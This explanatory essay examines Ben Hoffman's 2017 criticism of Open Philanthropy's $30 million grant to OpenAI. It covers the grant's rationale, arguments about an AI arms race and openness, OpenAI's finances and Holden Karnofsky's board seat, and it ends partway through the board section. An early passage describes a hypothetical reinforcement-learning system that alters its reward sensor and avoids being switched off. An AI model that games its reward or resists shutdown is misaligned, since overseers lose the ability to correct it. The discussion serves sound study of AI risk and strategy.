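# Ben Hoffman's criticism of the Open Philanthropy grant to OpenAI and of trust in effective altruism

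## The 2017 grant and Open Philanthropy's reasons for it

In March 2017 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker in San Francisco, announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a young nonprofit research laboratory. Open Philanthropy made the grant under its programme on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Within weeks Ben Hoffman, a blogger who also worried about those dangers, published three essays criticising the grant and the institutions behind it. He argued that OpenAI was making the problem worse, that Open Philanthropy had obtained the board seat mostly in exchange for its endorsement, and that the institutions of effective altruism were asking for more trust than their results justified. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find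 the ways of helping others that do the most good, and to act on them.

Hoffman writes as Benquo on a blog called Compass Rose. He once worked for GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Open Philanthropy grew out of. At the end of the third essay, *Effective Altruism is self-recommending*, he disclosed that job and said that he knew many people at the organisations he was discussing, but had no current affiliation with any of them and no personal complaint. He also shared much of their outlook. He believed that steering the far future in a better direction matters far more than any purely short-run improvement, and he feared that people would build a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task) before they had worked out how to tell it what they wanted. He did not work on that problem directly or give money to it, because he did not think anyone had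 a good plan. In the first essay, he warned that his opinion might change a lot after publication.

That first essay, Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, appeared about 3 April 2017, judging by the earliest reader comments. The second, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, followed about 19 April and discusses in only a few paragraphs what OpenAI received in exchange for the seat. The third and longest appeared about 21 April and extended the criticism to effective altruist institutions in general.

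### The organisations in early 2017

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched GiveWell in 2007 to recommend charities based on estimates of how much good they did per dollar. In 2011 GiveWell opened a research arm, GiveWell Labs, which could consider any giving opportunity in any field. GiveWell Labs partnered with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and in 2014 the partnership took the name Open Philanthropy Project. It became a separate organisation only on 1 June 2017, so Open Philanthropy was still legally part of GiveWell when it announced the OpenAI grant and when Hoffman wrote about it.

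GiveWell and Open Philanthropy had long worked differently. In *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, Karnofsky (2017) explained that GiveWell looked for evidence-backed, cost-effective charities on behalf of donors of all sizes, while Open Philanthropy advised a few very large donors and chose causes for their importance, neglectedness and tractability, "often with an emphasis on upside (and comfort with debatable judgment calls)". Taking a board seat at an AI laboratory was among the most debatable of these calls. Karnofsky gave the difference in approach as one reason for the split, because GiveWell had a reputation for being thorough and fairly uncontroversial, and he did not want Open Philanthropy's work to damage it.

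Open Philanthropy recommended grants, and Good Ventures paid for most of them. Good Ventures' own record of this grant, *OpenAI — General Support*, gives the same sum and month. In November 2025, Open Philanthropy changed its name again, to Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025). By September 2026 it had given away $7 billion, most of it from Moskovitz and Tuna, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

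OpenAI, founded in 2015 as a nonprofit, was little more than a year old at the time of the grant. Its mission was to build safe AI and spread the benefits as widely and evenly as possible. Its backers, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services, had committed $1 billion, but OpenAI said in its launch announcement, which Hoffman quotes, that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. The obvious comparison was DeepMind, a for-profit laboratory in London that Hoffman described as the standout organisation in advanced AI before OpenAI.

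Much of the dispute depends on a distinction between two kinds of research. Capability research, which Hoffman calls "capacity", makes AI systems more powerful. Alignment research, which he also calls AI safety, aims to make a system pursue the goals that people intend. Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, from May 2016, gives an example of why making a system more capable does not automatically align it. A reinforcement learning system receives a numerical reward and learns whatever behaviour raises it. DeepMind had built one that played Atari games, with the score as its reward, and because the system could only work the controller, it learned to play very well. A far more capable system with more freedom to act could alter the sensor that reports its reward so that it always showed the maximum, and then avoid being switched off for as long as possible. This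 would formally solve the problem the designers posed, but it is almost certainly not what they wanted, and the behaviour might not appear until the system was sophisticated enough to find that solution.

A laboratory can make rapid progress on capability while alignment stays unsolved, and for Hoffman the problem was which came first. OpenAI did both kinds of work, but Open Philanthropy wrote when it announced the grant that most of OpenAI's work at the time went into advancing the state of the art.

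### The terms

Open Philanthropy (2017) described the arrangement on a public page about the grant. OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years as general support, so it could spend the money on any of its work, including capability research. Karnofsky would join the board and oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week. He expected to argue for alignment research where there was promising work to do, for close analysis of the policy problems that advanced AI might bring, and for high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to connect OpenAI with groups that studied the risks full time, such as the Future of Humanity Institute, another of its grantees.

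OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about possible funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership instead. Open Philanthropy then visited OpenAI's office and talked with OpenAI's leadership, other AI laboratories, safety organisations and its own technical advisers. A grant for safety research would have paid for particular projects, and outsiders could later have asked what those projects had found. The partnership, which combined unrestricted money with a board seat, is harder to assess because its value depends on how much it influenced OpenAI's decisions.

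The sum was also far larger than anything the funder had given in this field before. Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* that it had recommended over $100 million in grants across all its causes in 2016, including about $11 million for AI risk. About half of that $11 million went to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The Future of Humanity Institute got roughly $2 million, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the organisations that Hoffman thought were working on the real problem, got $500,000. A single year's instalment to OpenAI nearly equalled the 2016 total for AI risk. In *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, Karnofsky put the AI-risk grants for 2017 at about $40 million, three quarters of it for OpenAI.

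### The case for the grant

Open Philanthropy thought general support for OpenAI would probably do some good by itself, but it wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", above all the chance to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. It did not claim that OpenAI was short of money. The rest of its reasoning explains why influence over this laboratory in particular might be so valuable.

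A year before the grant, Karnofsky had published his view of AI timing in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He used the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution, and he meant it to be more inclusive than superintelligence. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at at least 10 percent. He expected the results to be mostly good, but he saw two ways they could be catastrophic: someone might misuse the technology, or a powerful system might pursue a badly specified goal in ways its makers could not catch in time. He also warned that institutions "racing" to deploy powerful systems might fail to take sufficient precautions, a danger Hoffman would later accuse the grant of increasing.

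Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI did arrive that soon, the organisations building it would have a say in how it went. It looked for groups in industry that were explicitly working toward transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers, and it judged that OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. It thought a third company, Vicarious, might also qualify, but Vicarious published too little for it to be confident. Its assessment relied largely on the views of its technical advisers. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of them worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky.

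Such laboratories could help safety in ways that a specialist charity could not. As AI research moved from universities into companies, the companies would increasingly determine whether researchers could do technical safety work with good colleagues and career prospects. When a leading laboratory takes up safety research, researchers elsewhere are more likely to consider it respectable. Frontier laboratories would also help shape the policy discussion if transformative AI seemed close. Open Philanthropy therefore expected a partnership with one of them to increase safety work both inside and outside the laboratory. It also hoped to get to know top researchers and learn enough about the field to choose its other grants better.

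Open Philanthropy justified the size of the grant by arguing that AI risk would matter disproportionately if transformative AI came sooner than expected, within 20 years or less, and that in this case OpenAI was fairly likely to be "an extraordinarily important organization". It expected OpenAI to have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk and did not advance the state of the art. A funder could accept this argument without believing that transformative AI is near. Even at one chance in ten, the early scenario could justify most of a large grant if the stakes were high enough and money achieved more there than elsewhere. This reasoning fit Open Philanthropy's general policy of hits-based giving, which meant investing a lot for a relatively small chance of a very large effect.

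The reasoning is sound but incomplete, because it depends on the product of several factors and Open Philanthropy put a number on only one. It published no estimate of how likely one new director was to change OpenAI's actions, or of how likely the change was to be for the better. A small chance of enormous influence can justify a large grant, but the case is much weaker if the grant has a comparable chance of doing harm, and Open Philanthropy did not weigh that possibility on its grant page.

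Open Philanthropy had another argument, which depended less on forecasts. It found it very hard to predict or plan for anything ten or more years away. A grant for one line of research is useful only if the future turns out roughly as the funder imagined, whereas someone who works closely with a leading laboratory can see what is happening and respond. Much of Open Philanthropy's other work on AI was also meant to build a field and a culture that could react to many different situations. On this view, the plan was deliberately vague because specific plans for AI would soon be out of date. Hoffman would later complain that the funder was trying to take control of programs "without any specific plan".

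OpenAI could also take a sum that smaller groups could not, because Open Philanthropy disliked providing too large a share of any organisation's budget. According to a footnote that Hoffman reproduces, an organisation funded this way may become accountable mainly to its funder, who must then either give guidance that no other supporter balances or leave it with almost no accountability. OpenAI had plenty of other money, but several safety organisations did not, and a $30 million grant would have made any of them dependent on Open Philanthropy.

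### Openness, and the reasons left unpublished

Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it had initially disagreed with OpenAI, which had launched with an emphasis on distributing AI broadly. One source for the grant page is *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex. It argues that whether broad distribution is wise depends on how AI develops. Openness prevents any one owner from gaining too much power if progress is slow and the systems are easy to control, but it puts the technology within reach of the most careless person in the world if progress comes in a sudden leap and control is hard. Open Philanthropy took no firm side. It thought broad distribution might be a promising way to reduce risk but might equally be the opposite, for instance if institutions needed to keep some major breakthroughs secure.

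By March 2017 Open Philanthropy believed the gap had closed. OpenAI's more recent publications were consistent with the cautious view, and Open Philanthropy was "no longer aware of any clear disagreements", though it expected the two organisations to start from different assumptions and would not be surprised if disputes arose later. It counted this combination of shared values and different starting points in the grant's favour because it expected productive discussion to result. This reasoning is somewhat strained, since a board seat is most valuable when the laboratory would otherwise do something the new director thinks unwise, and Open Philanthropy could not then name such a thing. The grant is probably best understood as buying a say in future disagreements.

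The page was a summary written by someone other than the grant investigator. The investigator and OpenAI staff reviewed it before it went up. In it, Open Philanthropy promised to review the grant informally each year and more fully before any renewal. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would be "prohibitively difficult to communicate our full thinking" on why this grant was so much bigger than the others, and offered the points above as "a few notes". One reader of Hoffman's second essay suggested that the money might be for a neglected project at OpenAI that the two organisations had good reason to keep secret. Hoffman replied that anyone can claim to have secret plans, and that he was considering only the explanations Open Philanthropy had actually given.

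## Whether OpenAI made an AI arms race more likely

In his first essay, Hoffman argued that people worried about superintelligence should not have wanted OpenAI to exist. Since nobody knew which research would lead to superintelligence, he considered two cases. If OpenAI and DeepMind were doing that research, OpenAI had taken away DeepMind's lead, and its published results would help other rivals catch up. If they were not, OpenAI was presenting ordinary capability research as a route to safe superintelligence, and it would draw money, attention and talent away from groups such as MIRI that worked on alignment directly. He thought the second case was more likely.

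### Why a lead matters

Hoffman expected alignment to be harder than capability, so a team in a hurry would probably have a powerful system before it had a safe one. A lead over its rivals would give such a team time for safety checks. Suppose a laboratory has just built a very powerful system and needs one more year to check it. If its nearest rival is two years behind, the laboratory can finish its checks with a year to spare, even if the rival skips its own. If the rival is only six months behind but also spends a year on checks, the laboratory will still finish first, in month 12 rather than month 18. But a rival that skips the checks can release its system in month 6, when the laboratory is only halfway through. A laboratory that expects this has to cut its own checks in half or let the unchecked system come first.

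So if the laboratories do not trust each other, a lead protects the leader only if it is longer than the checks take. Hoffman thought they would not trust each other, because each team has better reason to trust itself than to trust the other. Even if neither team is reckless, one may skip some steps for fear of what the other might release. The other team then notices, worries that its rival is about to destroy the world, and hurries out a system it believes is probably safe.

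How much the skipped checks matter depends on how quickly AI improves afterwards. If progress stays gradual, even past human level, people may have time to find and correct the faults in a hastily released system. Hoffman was mainly worried about a "fast takeoff", in which an AI passes some threshold and then improves itself faster than people can respond. Its makers would have no chance to go back and do the checks they had skipped. A fast takeoff also gives laboratories more reason to hurry, because whoever comes second may have no say in the result.

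### Openness

When OpenAI launched, Altman told an interviewer that everything it developed would be available to everyone. He thought many AIs in many hands could stop the occasional bad actor, but nothing could stop a single AI vastly more powerful than the rest. Hoffman referred his readers to two people who had worried about this plan. On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who will test his AI for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has less work to do, so Dr. Good needs a head start, which he might get if the best researchers join his team. But if Dr. Good publishes everything he discovers, Dr. Amoral can download the plans and switch the machine on while Dr. Good is still testing.

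The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2016) argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that if everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their data and computing power, so more of them will be near the front. He considered a safety mechanism that takes six months to build and that nobody can start on until the rest of the AI works. A leader in a close race who stops for those six months may lose to someone less careful. The leader may also lose if safety makes the system slower, say by a factor of a hundred. And as the number of competitors grows, so does the chance that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance of doing so (again, a made-up figure), the chance that at least one of ten competitors would is about 65 percent.

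Bostrom expected openness to do good in the short run and to speed up AI only modestly, and he did not conclude that it was bad overall. He thought it also reduced the chance that a small group would control the future, which was Musk's stated reason for wanting openness. But Bostrom doubted that many AIs would keep each other in check, since AIs built from the same published code might all have the same flaw.

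Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher at OpenAI and a former housemate of Hoffman's, replied in the comments on Hoffman's blog. He agreed that openness makes coordination harder, other things being equal, but he thought the effect was small. He argued that there had never been much prospect of a monopoly on AI, and that access to results from 2017 would matter less to anyone joining the race later than access to hardware and researchers. He added that openness among competitors could make them more cooperative. A reader of the LessWrong copy of Hoffman's essay explained that people who suspect a secret project will start their own or try to sabotage it, and that they have less reason to do either if they can see what the other side is doing. This is a fair answer to the problem of trust between laboratories that already compete, but it doesn't address Dr. Amoral, who may be able to compete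 only because he can download the plans.

OpenAI's founders did not intend to share everything forever. In January 2016, weeks after the launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk that it would "make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. Musk answered "Yup", according to emails that OpenAI later published. In a passage that VentureBeat quoted, Sutskever said sharing everything was right for the time being "for recruitment purposes".

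Hoffman did not have these emails in 2017, but readers told him that OpenAI was already less open than its name suggested, and that Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, had said they would not release anything dangerous. Hoffman called this "strategic ambiguity". He argued that if a laboratory publicly promises something that experts think is harmful, people should object to the promise, whatever insiders say about it. But his readers were right about what OpenAI would do. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or how the model was trained.

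Christiano also turned out to be largely right about hardware. While building an AI for the video game Dota in 2017, OpenAI found that it would need far more computing power than it had imagined, and Sutskever wrote that July that its spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially every year. Few of the careless people Alexander had in mind can afford that. Some published results probably still mattered. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published "scaling laws", which showed how predictably language models improve with more data and computing power, and any rich competitor could use them to decide what to buy.

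### Whether DeepMind had a lead to lose

Hoffman's argument about the race also assumed that DeepMind had been well ahead of everyone else. One reader said this was wrong, because Google Brain (then separate from DeepMind), Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all had large research groups older than OpenAI, and DeepMind was the top group only in reinforcement learning. Hoffman admitted that this was plausible and that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, might just be very good at self-promotion. He added that Open Philanthropy seemed to have made the same mistake.

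Another reader, Andrew Schreiber, agreed that an arms race was coming but thought OpenAI's part in it was tiny compared with that of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo had beaten the Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 and then won 60 games in a row against other professionals. Go matters far more in Korea, Japan and China than chess does in the West, and Schreiber expected their scientists and officials to respond. Japan was already building a supercomputer for machine learning. A third reader pointed out that Korea had cited AlphaGo when it increased its spending on AI. If they were right, DeepMind, whose lead Hoffman wanted to preserve, had done the most to start a race in Asia.

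Some LessWrong readers thought the real race would be between the American and Chinese governments, and that closing OpenAI would not prevent it. Someone replied that every additional competitor still makes a settlement harder to negotiate. Christiano accepted this as a general rule but thought Hoffman exaggerated it. He wrote that one more group with good intentions was nearly as likely to improve coordination as to harm it, because groups that make credible commitments can work together as closely as they like. He asked whether Hoffman, if he were Musk and believed that Google and DeepMind would probably do something destructive, would leave AI to them because a new laboratory would add to the competition.

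In the example of the laboratory six months ahead, Christiano argued that the short lead does no harm if the rival can be relied on to do its checks. He thought the real disagreement was whether OpenAI would be more committed than the others to making AI go well. Musk distrusted DeepMind, and in a 2016 email to OpenAI's leaders, quoted by bdnews24 (2025), he feared that it wanted to build "one mind to rule the world". Windows Central reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also said the founders did not trust Hassabis with so much power and wanted a "countervailing force".

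Some early evidence supported Christiano's view. In June 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind researchers jointly published a method for training AI systems from human preferences, and a reader posted it under Hoffman's essay as a sign that the two laboratories were cooperating on safety.

### How the race began

Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, gives the company's side of the story. According to the LessWrong *Book review* of it, Hassabis had hoped to manage the dangers of AI by gathering the best developers into a single team, like the Manhattan Project. Musk attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, heard its plans, and then helped found OpenAI as a competitor, which made Hassabis furious. This supports Hoffman's claim that OpenAI damaged a real, if optimistic, plan to avoid competition.

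The larger change came in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Until then, AI companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models. The review reports that OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Hoffman had warned in 2017 that laboratories would make this kind of mistake, rushing for fear of each other, although he had in mind superintelligence, which is far more dangerous than a chatbot. Mallaby writes that once consumers had taken to ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Five months later Hassabis told him, "This is wartime". Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023 to "significantly accelerate" its progress (Alba and Love, 2023, *Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams*).

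Dario Amodei, whom Hoffman had named among the people at OpenAI who worked on safety, left with several colleagues and in 2021 founded Anthropic, the subject of the rumour. Like OpenAI, Anthropic began as a group of people who were worried about AI and thought they could develop it more responsibly than the existing laboratories. Their good intentions led them to create another competitor, which is now one of OpenAI's main rivals.

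No company has held a comfortable lead since. OpenAI went into a "code red" at the end of 2025 in response to Google's Gemini model, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that by August 2026 Google DeepMind was trying to catch up for the second time in four years and struggling to keep its top researchers. According to Ahmed's *Forget the chatbot wars* (2026), Hassabis still says that getting advanced AI "safely over the line for humanity" matters more than the commercial race, but he told a London audience that this would be very hard in the present geopolitical climate.

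All this shows that there is a race, but whether OpenAI caused it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Hoffman remarked in 2017 that without OpenAI, its researchers would presumably be doing AI research somewhere else. LessWrong users ran into the same difficulty in August 2020 when they debated whether OpenAI was increasing the risk of a catastrophe, because a world in which its researchers had vanished would be very different from one in which they worked for Google. Some thought OpenAI was reducing the time left to solve alignment. Others admired its caution about releasing models and its cap on investors' profits.

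It probably mattered where the researchers worked. The *Book review* says that Hassabis and his colleagues looked down on OpenAI's approach as brute-force engineering, and that around 2019 DeepMind underestimated how much AI would gain from scale. If the same people had worked at DeepMind, they might well have built large language models later, and Google might have waited longer to release them. But Google had the staff and computing power to recover within about three years of ChatGPT, and by 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had made the race "genuinely multipolar", according to The Wire. Mallaby leans toward thinking that a race was inevitable. His reviewer is not convinced, because much of the book suggests that Musk and Altman started one for reasons unrelated to China, and because hostile states have cooperated on nuclear non-proliferation.

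OpenAI probably made the race start sooner and made it fiercer, but it is hard to believe that there would have been no race without OpenAI. This is enough to support Hoffman's claim, since he said only that OpenAI made a race more likely, and an earlier race leaves less time for alignment. His assumption that DeepMind would otherwise have been free to take its time is less convincing. Google had owned DeepMind since 2014, and Hassabis was at odds with Google's chief executive by about 2017, so Hassabis might not have been able to hold back a powerful system for a year of checks even if DeepMind had been far ahead.

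### Money and attention for alignment

Hoffman thought it more likely that OpenAI and DeepMind were mostly not working on anything relevant to superintelligence. That guess now looks wrong, since both laboratories have since built some of the most capable AI systems in the world. But part of his argument does not depend on it, because even a laboratory on the path to superintelligence could draw people into the wrong kind of safety research.

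Several readers expected the opposite. Like Open Philanthropy, Jeffrey Ladish thought a strong laboratory could make safety research respectable. He thought MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute could not, because they could offer nothing as credible as real advances in machine learning. In reply to a similar comment, Hoffman said that some researchers had to do the safety work, because treating safety as a prestigious word was not enough. He thought OpenAI was watering down the idea of safety, for instance by implying that widespread access to AI was a safety measure.

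Sarah Constantin, another reader, was more specific about what might be lost. MIRI's researchers had assumed an AI that could do whatever it wanted, including rewrite itself, and asked how to give it the right goals. Christiano worked on "prosaic AI", meaning powerful systems built with more or less existing methods, and looked for safeguards to build into how they learn. Constantin saw nothing wrong with starting on this easier problem, but she worried that, with OpenAI as the most visible institution in the field, technical people would mistake it for the whole problem. They had a strong incentive to do so, because it let them work on safety within an ordinary machine learning career. She expected the real problem to require entirely new fields of mathematics or computer science.

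Christiano replied that MIRI thought his problem was impossible rather than too easy. He put the odds that his approach could work at about 50-50, and he wanted people to try the easy approaches thoroughly before uniting behind a very hard one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought both descriptions were right, because Christiano's approach would be far easier if it worked but probably wouldn't work. Hoffman thought it more than 50 percent likely that MIRI was right and that advanced AI would need qualitatively different safety work. He added that if prosaic methods were enough, "AI safety" would not need its own name, because it would just be part of capability research. Later events partly support this. The method that OpenAI and DeepMind published in June 2017 became part of how OpenAI trained ChatGPT, so it helped to produce the commercial race as well as better-behaved systems.

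Constantin was right about where the field would go. Much alignment research now takes place inside AI companies, on the systems they sell, and a machine-learning researcher can move into it without giving up a career. It is unclear how much harm this has done, because nobody has yet shown whether methods that work on today's systems will work on a superintelligence.

Hoffman also suspected that OpenAI would eventually make it harder for organisations working on long-run safety to raise funds, which is easier to check. But seven months after the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, up from $500,000 in 2016. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* gives two main reasons. An outstanding machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a theory of how to assign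 sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Open Philanthropy had also made several more grants in the field, so it worried less that a large one would look like too strong an endorsement. The biggest of those grants went to OpenAI, so the OpenAI grant may even have made MIRI's easier to approve.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020, which brought the three grants to about $14.1 million. MIRI might have received more if OpenAI had never existed, but Open Philanthropy had a separate reason to hold back. It remained sceptical of MIRI's research even when it set out in 2017 to pay for about half of MIRI's budget.

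## What the money and the board seat bought

Open Philanthropy obtained a seat on OpenAI's board for $30 million, only 3 percent of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. Some people thought this was a bargain. In his second essay, Hoffman argued that the small sum implied Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI something more valuable than the money. If the money hardly mattered to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. By becoming a donor, he argued, Open Philanthropy was publicly vouching for OpenAI as a laboratory that would make AI safe.

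A reader objected that nobody seemed to have taken the grant as proof that OpenAI was serious about safety. Hoffman replied that he worried less about people who already knew the field than about someone who came to it a year later, wondering where to put money or effort. This newcomer would find OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's safety grants and assume it was a good place to help. If MIRI and other safety groups funded by Open Philanthropy had not spoken out about OpenAI's problems either, the newcomer would think the whole field agreed.

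Hoffman also thought that a grant larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants put together made those other groups look unimportant.

### The replies to the essay

The blogger Aceso Under Glass, who disclosed a friendship with someone closely connected to both organisations, thought Hoffman had assumed a social motive without evidence. She had no inside information, but made up some innocent explanations to show that several motives fitted the same facts. OpenAI might have been happy to give Karnofsky a seat for free, but charged for it to make it easier to turn away other organisations. Or Open Philanthropy might have wanted to spend $30 million on AI and found nobody else who could use that much. She also asked why OpenAI would need anyone's approval, since it was fully funded, had famous founders and was hiring all the people it wanted.

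Hoffman answered that the second story contradicted the grant page, which gave the partnership as the main benefit. He thought most of the first was probably true but also fitted his own explanation. If OpenAI had only wanted Karnofsky's advice, it could have invited him for a talk. Giving money and getting a say in decisions looked to him much more like a trade. He also worried that if people invent a cooperative reason for every puzzling action, they cannot hold anyone to common standards. The worry is reasonable, but it doesn't answer Aceso's objection. Hoffman had inferred what OpenAI wanted almost entirely from the price, so his argument depended on the 3 percent figure.

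A commenter he calls Kelsey questioned that figure. OpenAI's backers had pledged a billion dollars, but this did not mean that OpenAI had close to that much in the bank, and $30 million might be a large share of what it could spend. Kelsey also suggested that the three years might be a trial, after which Open Philanthropy could keep paying $10 million a year or more if the partnership was useful.

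Hoffman found this plausible but thought it left Open Philanthropy no better off. If the donation substantially enlarged OpenAI, Open Philanthropy was paying to expand an organisation that, in his view, increased the danger from AI. Otherwise, it was giving its endorsement in exchange.

### How much $30 million was to OpenAI

Kelsey was right about the pledge. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk used to say he put $100M in OpenAI* (2023) found from OpenAI's tax filings that the organization had received only $133.2 million in donations from its founding through 2021. Open Philanthropy's grant, paid as three gifts of $10 million, was therefore between a fifth and a quarter of all donations to OpenAI in those years.

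According to OpenAI (2024), Musk said they should announce $1 billion, and he gave less than $45 million himself. TechCrunch found that another announced backer, YC Research, never gave anything, and it found no record of a gift from Thiel. Hoffman could not have known this in 2017, but he could have seen from OpenAI's launch announcement that $1 billion was the wrong number to compare the grant with.

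The yearly accounts in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a database entry that collects the same filings, show how little OpenAI had to spare.

| Year | Donations | Spending | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | $2.6 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | $7.1 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | $2.2 million |

The grant Open Philanthropy announced was more than twice what OpenAI had received in all of 2016. Two of the three gifts, totaling $20 million, had arrived by the end of 2018. Without them, and with the same spending, OpenAI would have ended that year owing about $18 million more than it owned.

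Altman described the same shortage in court. Musk had sued him and OpenAI in 2024 over its conversion from a charity into a business. In 2026, a jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* reports Altman's testimony that OpenAI was running "on a shoestring" and would soon run out of cash. OpenAI had hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 and raised just under $50 million. Good Ventures, which paid for Open Philanthropy's grant, was among the major donors. As a defendant, Altman had reason to stress the trouble Musk's withdrawal had caused, but the tax filings support his figure.

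The trial exhibits also include a funding plan from February 2016. According to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), Musk would give $20 million a year for three years, Altman $10 million a year, and all other donors $5 million a year combined. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year was as much as Altman had planned to give, and twice what the two men had expected from all other donors. In August 2017, five months after the grant, Musk told his money manager to keep withholding his usual quarterly gift of $5 million, so Open Philanthropy's instalments must have mattered even more after that.

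So the grant substantially enlarged OpenAI's budget, and Hoffman's inference about endorsement fails. A laboratory with so little money in reserve had an ordinary reason to welcome a donor with $30 million, and OpenAI had itself approached Open Philanthropy about funding. But Open Philanthropy still faces the other half of his dilemma. The money was unrestricted, most of OpenAI's work was capability research, and computing was becoming one of its largest costs. TechCrunch puts OpenAI's cloud computing bill at $7.9 million in 2017 and $30.6 million in 2018. If Hoffman was right that OpenAI made an arms race more likely, Open Philanthropy helped pay for the work that did so.

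OpenAI may well have wanted the endorsement too. In June 2015 Altman had suggested Moskovitz to Musk as one of five people, along with Bill Gates, who might govern the new laboratory. In a January 2018 email that OpenAI later published, Brockman told Musk, "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground." He thought that to keep it, OpenAI should try to remain a nonprofit and put more effort into safety. Support from a respected funder of safety research would presumably have helped it do so. But Musk does not seem to have thought that Karnofsky's presence on the board counted for much. Earlier the same day he had called the board "very weak" and asked for "highly credible people" to join it.

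In July 2019 Microsoft invested about $1 billion in OpenAI's new for-profit company, roughly half of it in cloud computing credits. After that, Open Philanthropy's $30 million really was less than 3 percent of what OpenAI had raised, but the grant had been much more important in the two years before.

### What OpenAI would have done without the grant

The grant's large share of the budget does not necessarily mean it had a large effect, because someone else might have supplied the money. Moskovitz made this argument on a philanthropy forum in March 2023, after rereading some messages from the time of the grant and talking to Karnofsky. He put the chance that OpenAI needed the grant to start at effectively zero. This is certainly right, since OpenAI was already more than a year old, but few serious critics had claimed otherwise. They were more concerned that the grant had helped it grow faster.

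Moskovitz thought the grant had not sped up AI development. Without it, he expected that OpenAI would have run out of money sooner and created its for-profit company before 2019, or that its other early donors would have given more. TechCrunch quotes his hope that "we actually slowed acceleration by participating". The $30 million would cover about a year of OpenAI's spending at its 2017 rate, or about seven months at its 2018 rate, so without the grant OpenAI might have needed investors roughly that much sooner.

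Another participant replied that advanced research depends heavily on luck, and that money buys more attempts. A laboratory whose expensive experiment produces nothing impressive can adjust the settings and try again, or drop the approach, and the choice may depend on how much cash is left. The participant compared this to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, where one ball in a hundred is a winner, meaning a model good enough to attract a huge investment. On those invented odds, the $103 million that OpenAI received from everyone else would give it about a 64 percent chance of at least one winner, and Open Philanthropy's $30 million would raise that to about 74 percent.

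Moskovitz thought the comparison was misleading, because OpenAI did not need a winning ball to stay in business. It only had to raise another $30 million when its cash ran out, at whatever valuation it could get, and investors would pay that for far less than a breakthrough. He had seen this as a director of Vicarious, another AI laboratory, where modest results and an investor who liked the story were enough. He also said that OpenAI could in theory have drawn on the original $1 billion pledge.

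He was probably wrong about the pledge, since Musk had suspended his gifts and OpenAI raised only half of what it wanted in 2018. His claim about investors was better supported. In the same January 2018 email, Brockman reported some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments". That December, Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two more years, even with aggressive growth. The grant therefore probably delayed OpenAI's turn to investors by some months and gave it a little more room to experiment. It is hard to say which of these effects mattered more to how fast AI advanced, or whether the grant sped it up overall.

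If the money was so easy to replace, Hoffman could ask again why OpenAI gave up a board seat for it. Moskovitz answered that young companies routinely give seats to their main backers and lose little by it. He remembered Altman giving Open Philanthropy a friendly invitation to join in, with no hard feelings if it declined. This explanation is simpler than a secret exchange of the seat for an endorsement. But it also makes the seat sound less valuable, and Open Philanthropy had given the seat as its main reason for the grant.

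### Karnofsky and his successors on the board

Karnofsky was an unpaid director from 2017 to 2021, according to the filings on ProPublica. At first he was one of about five directors, including Musk, Altman and Brockman. By 2021 the board had roughly doubled in size, so his vote counted for less.

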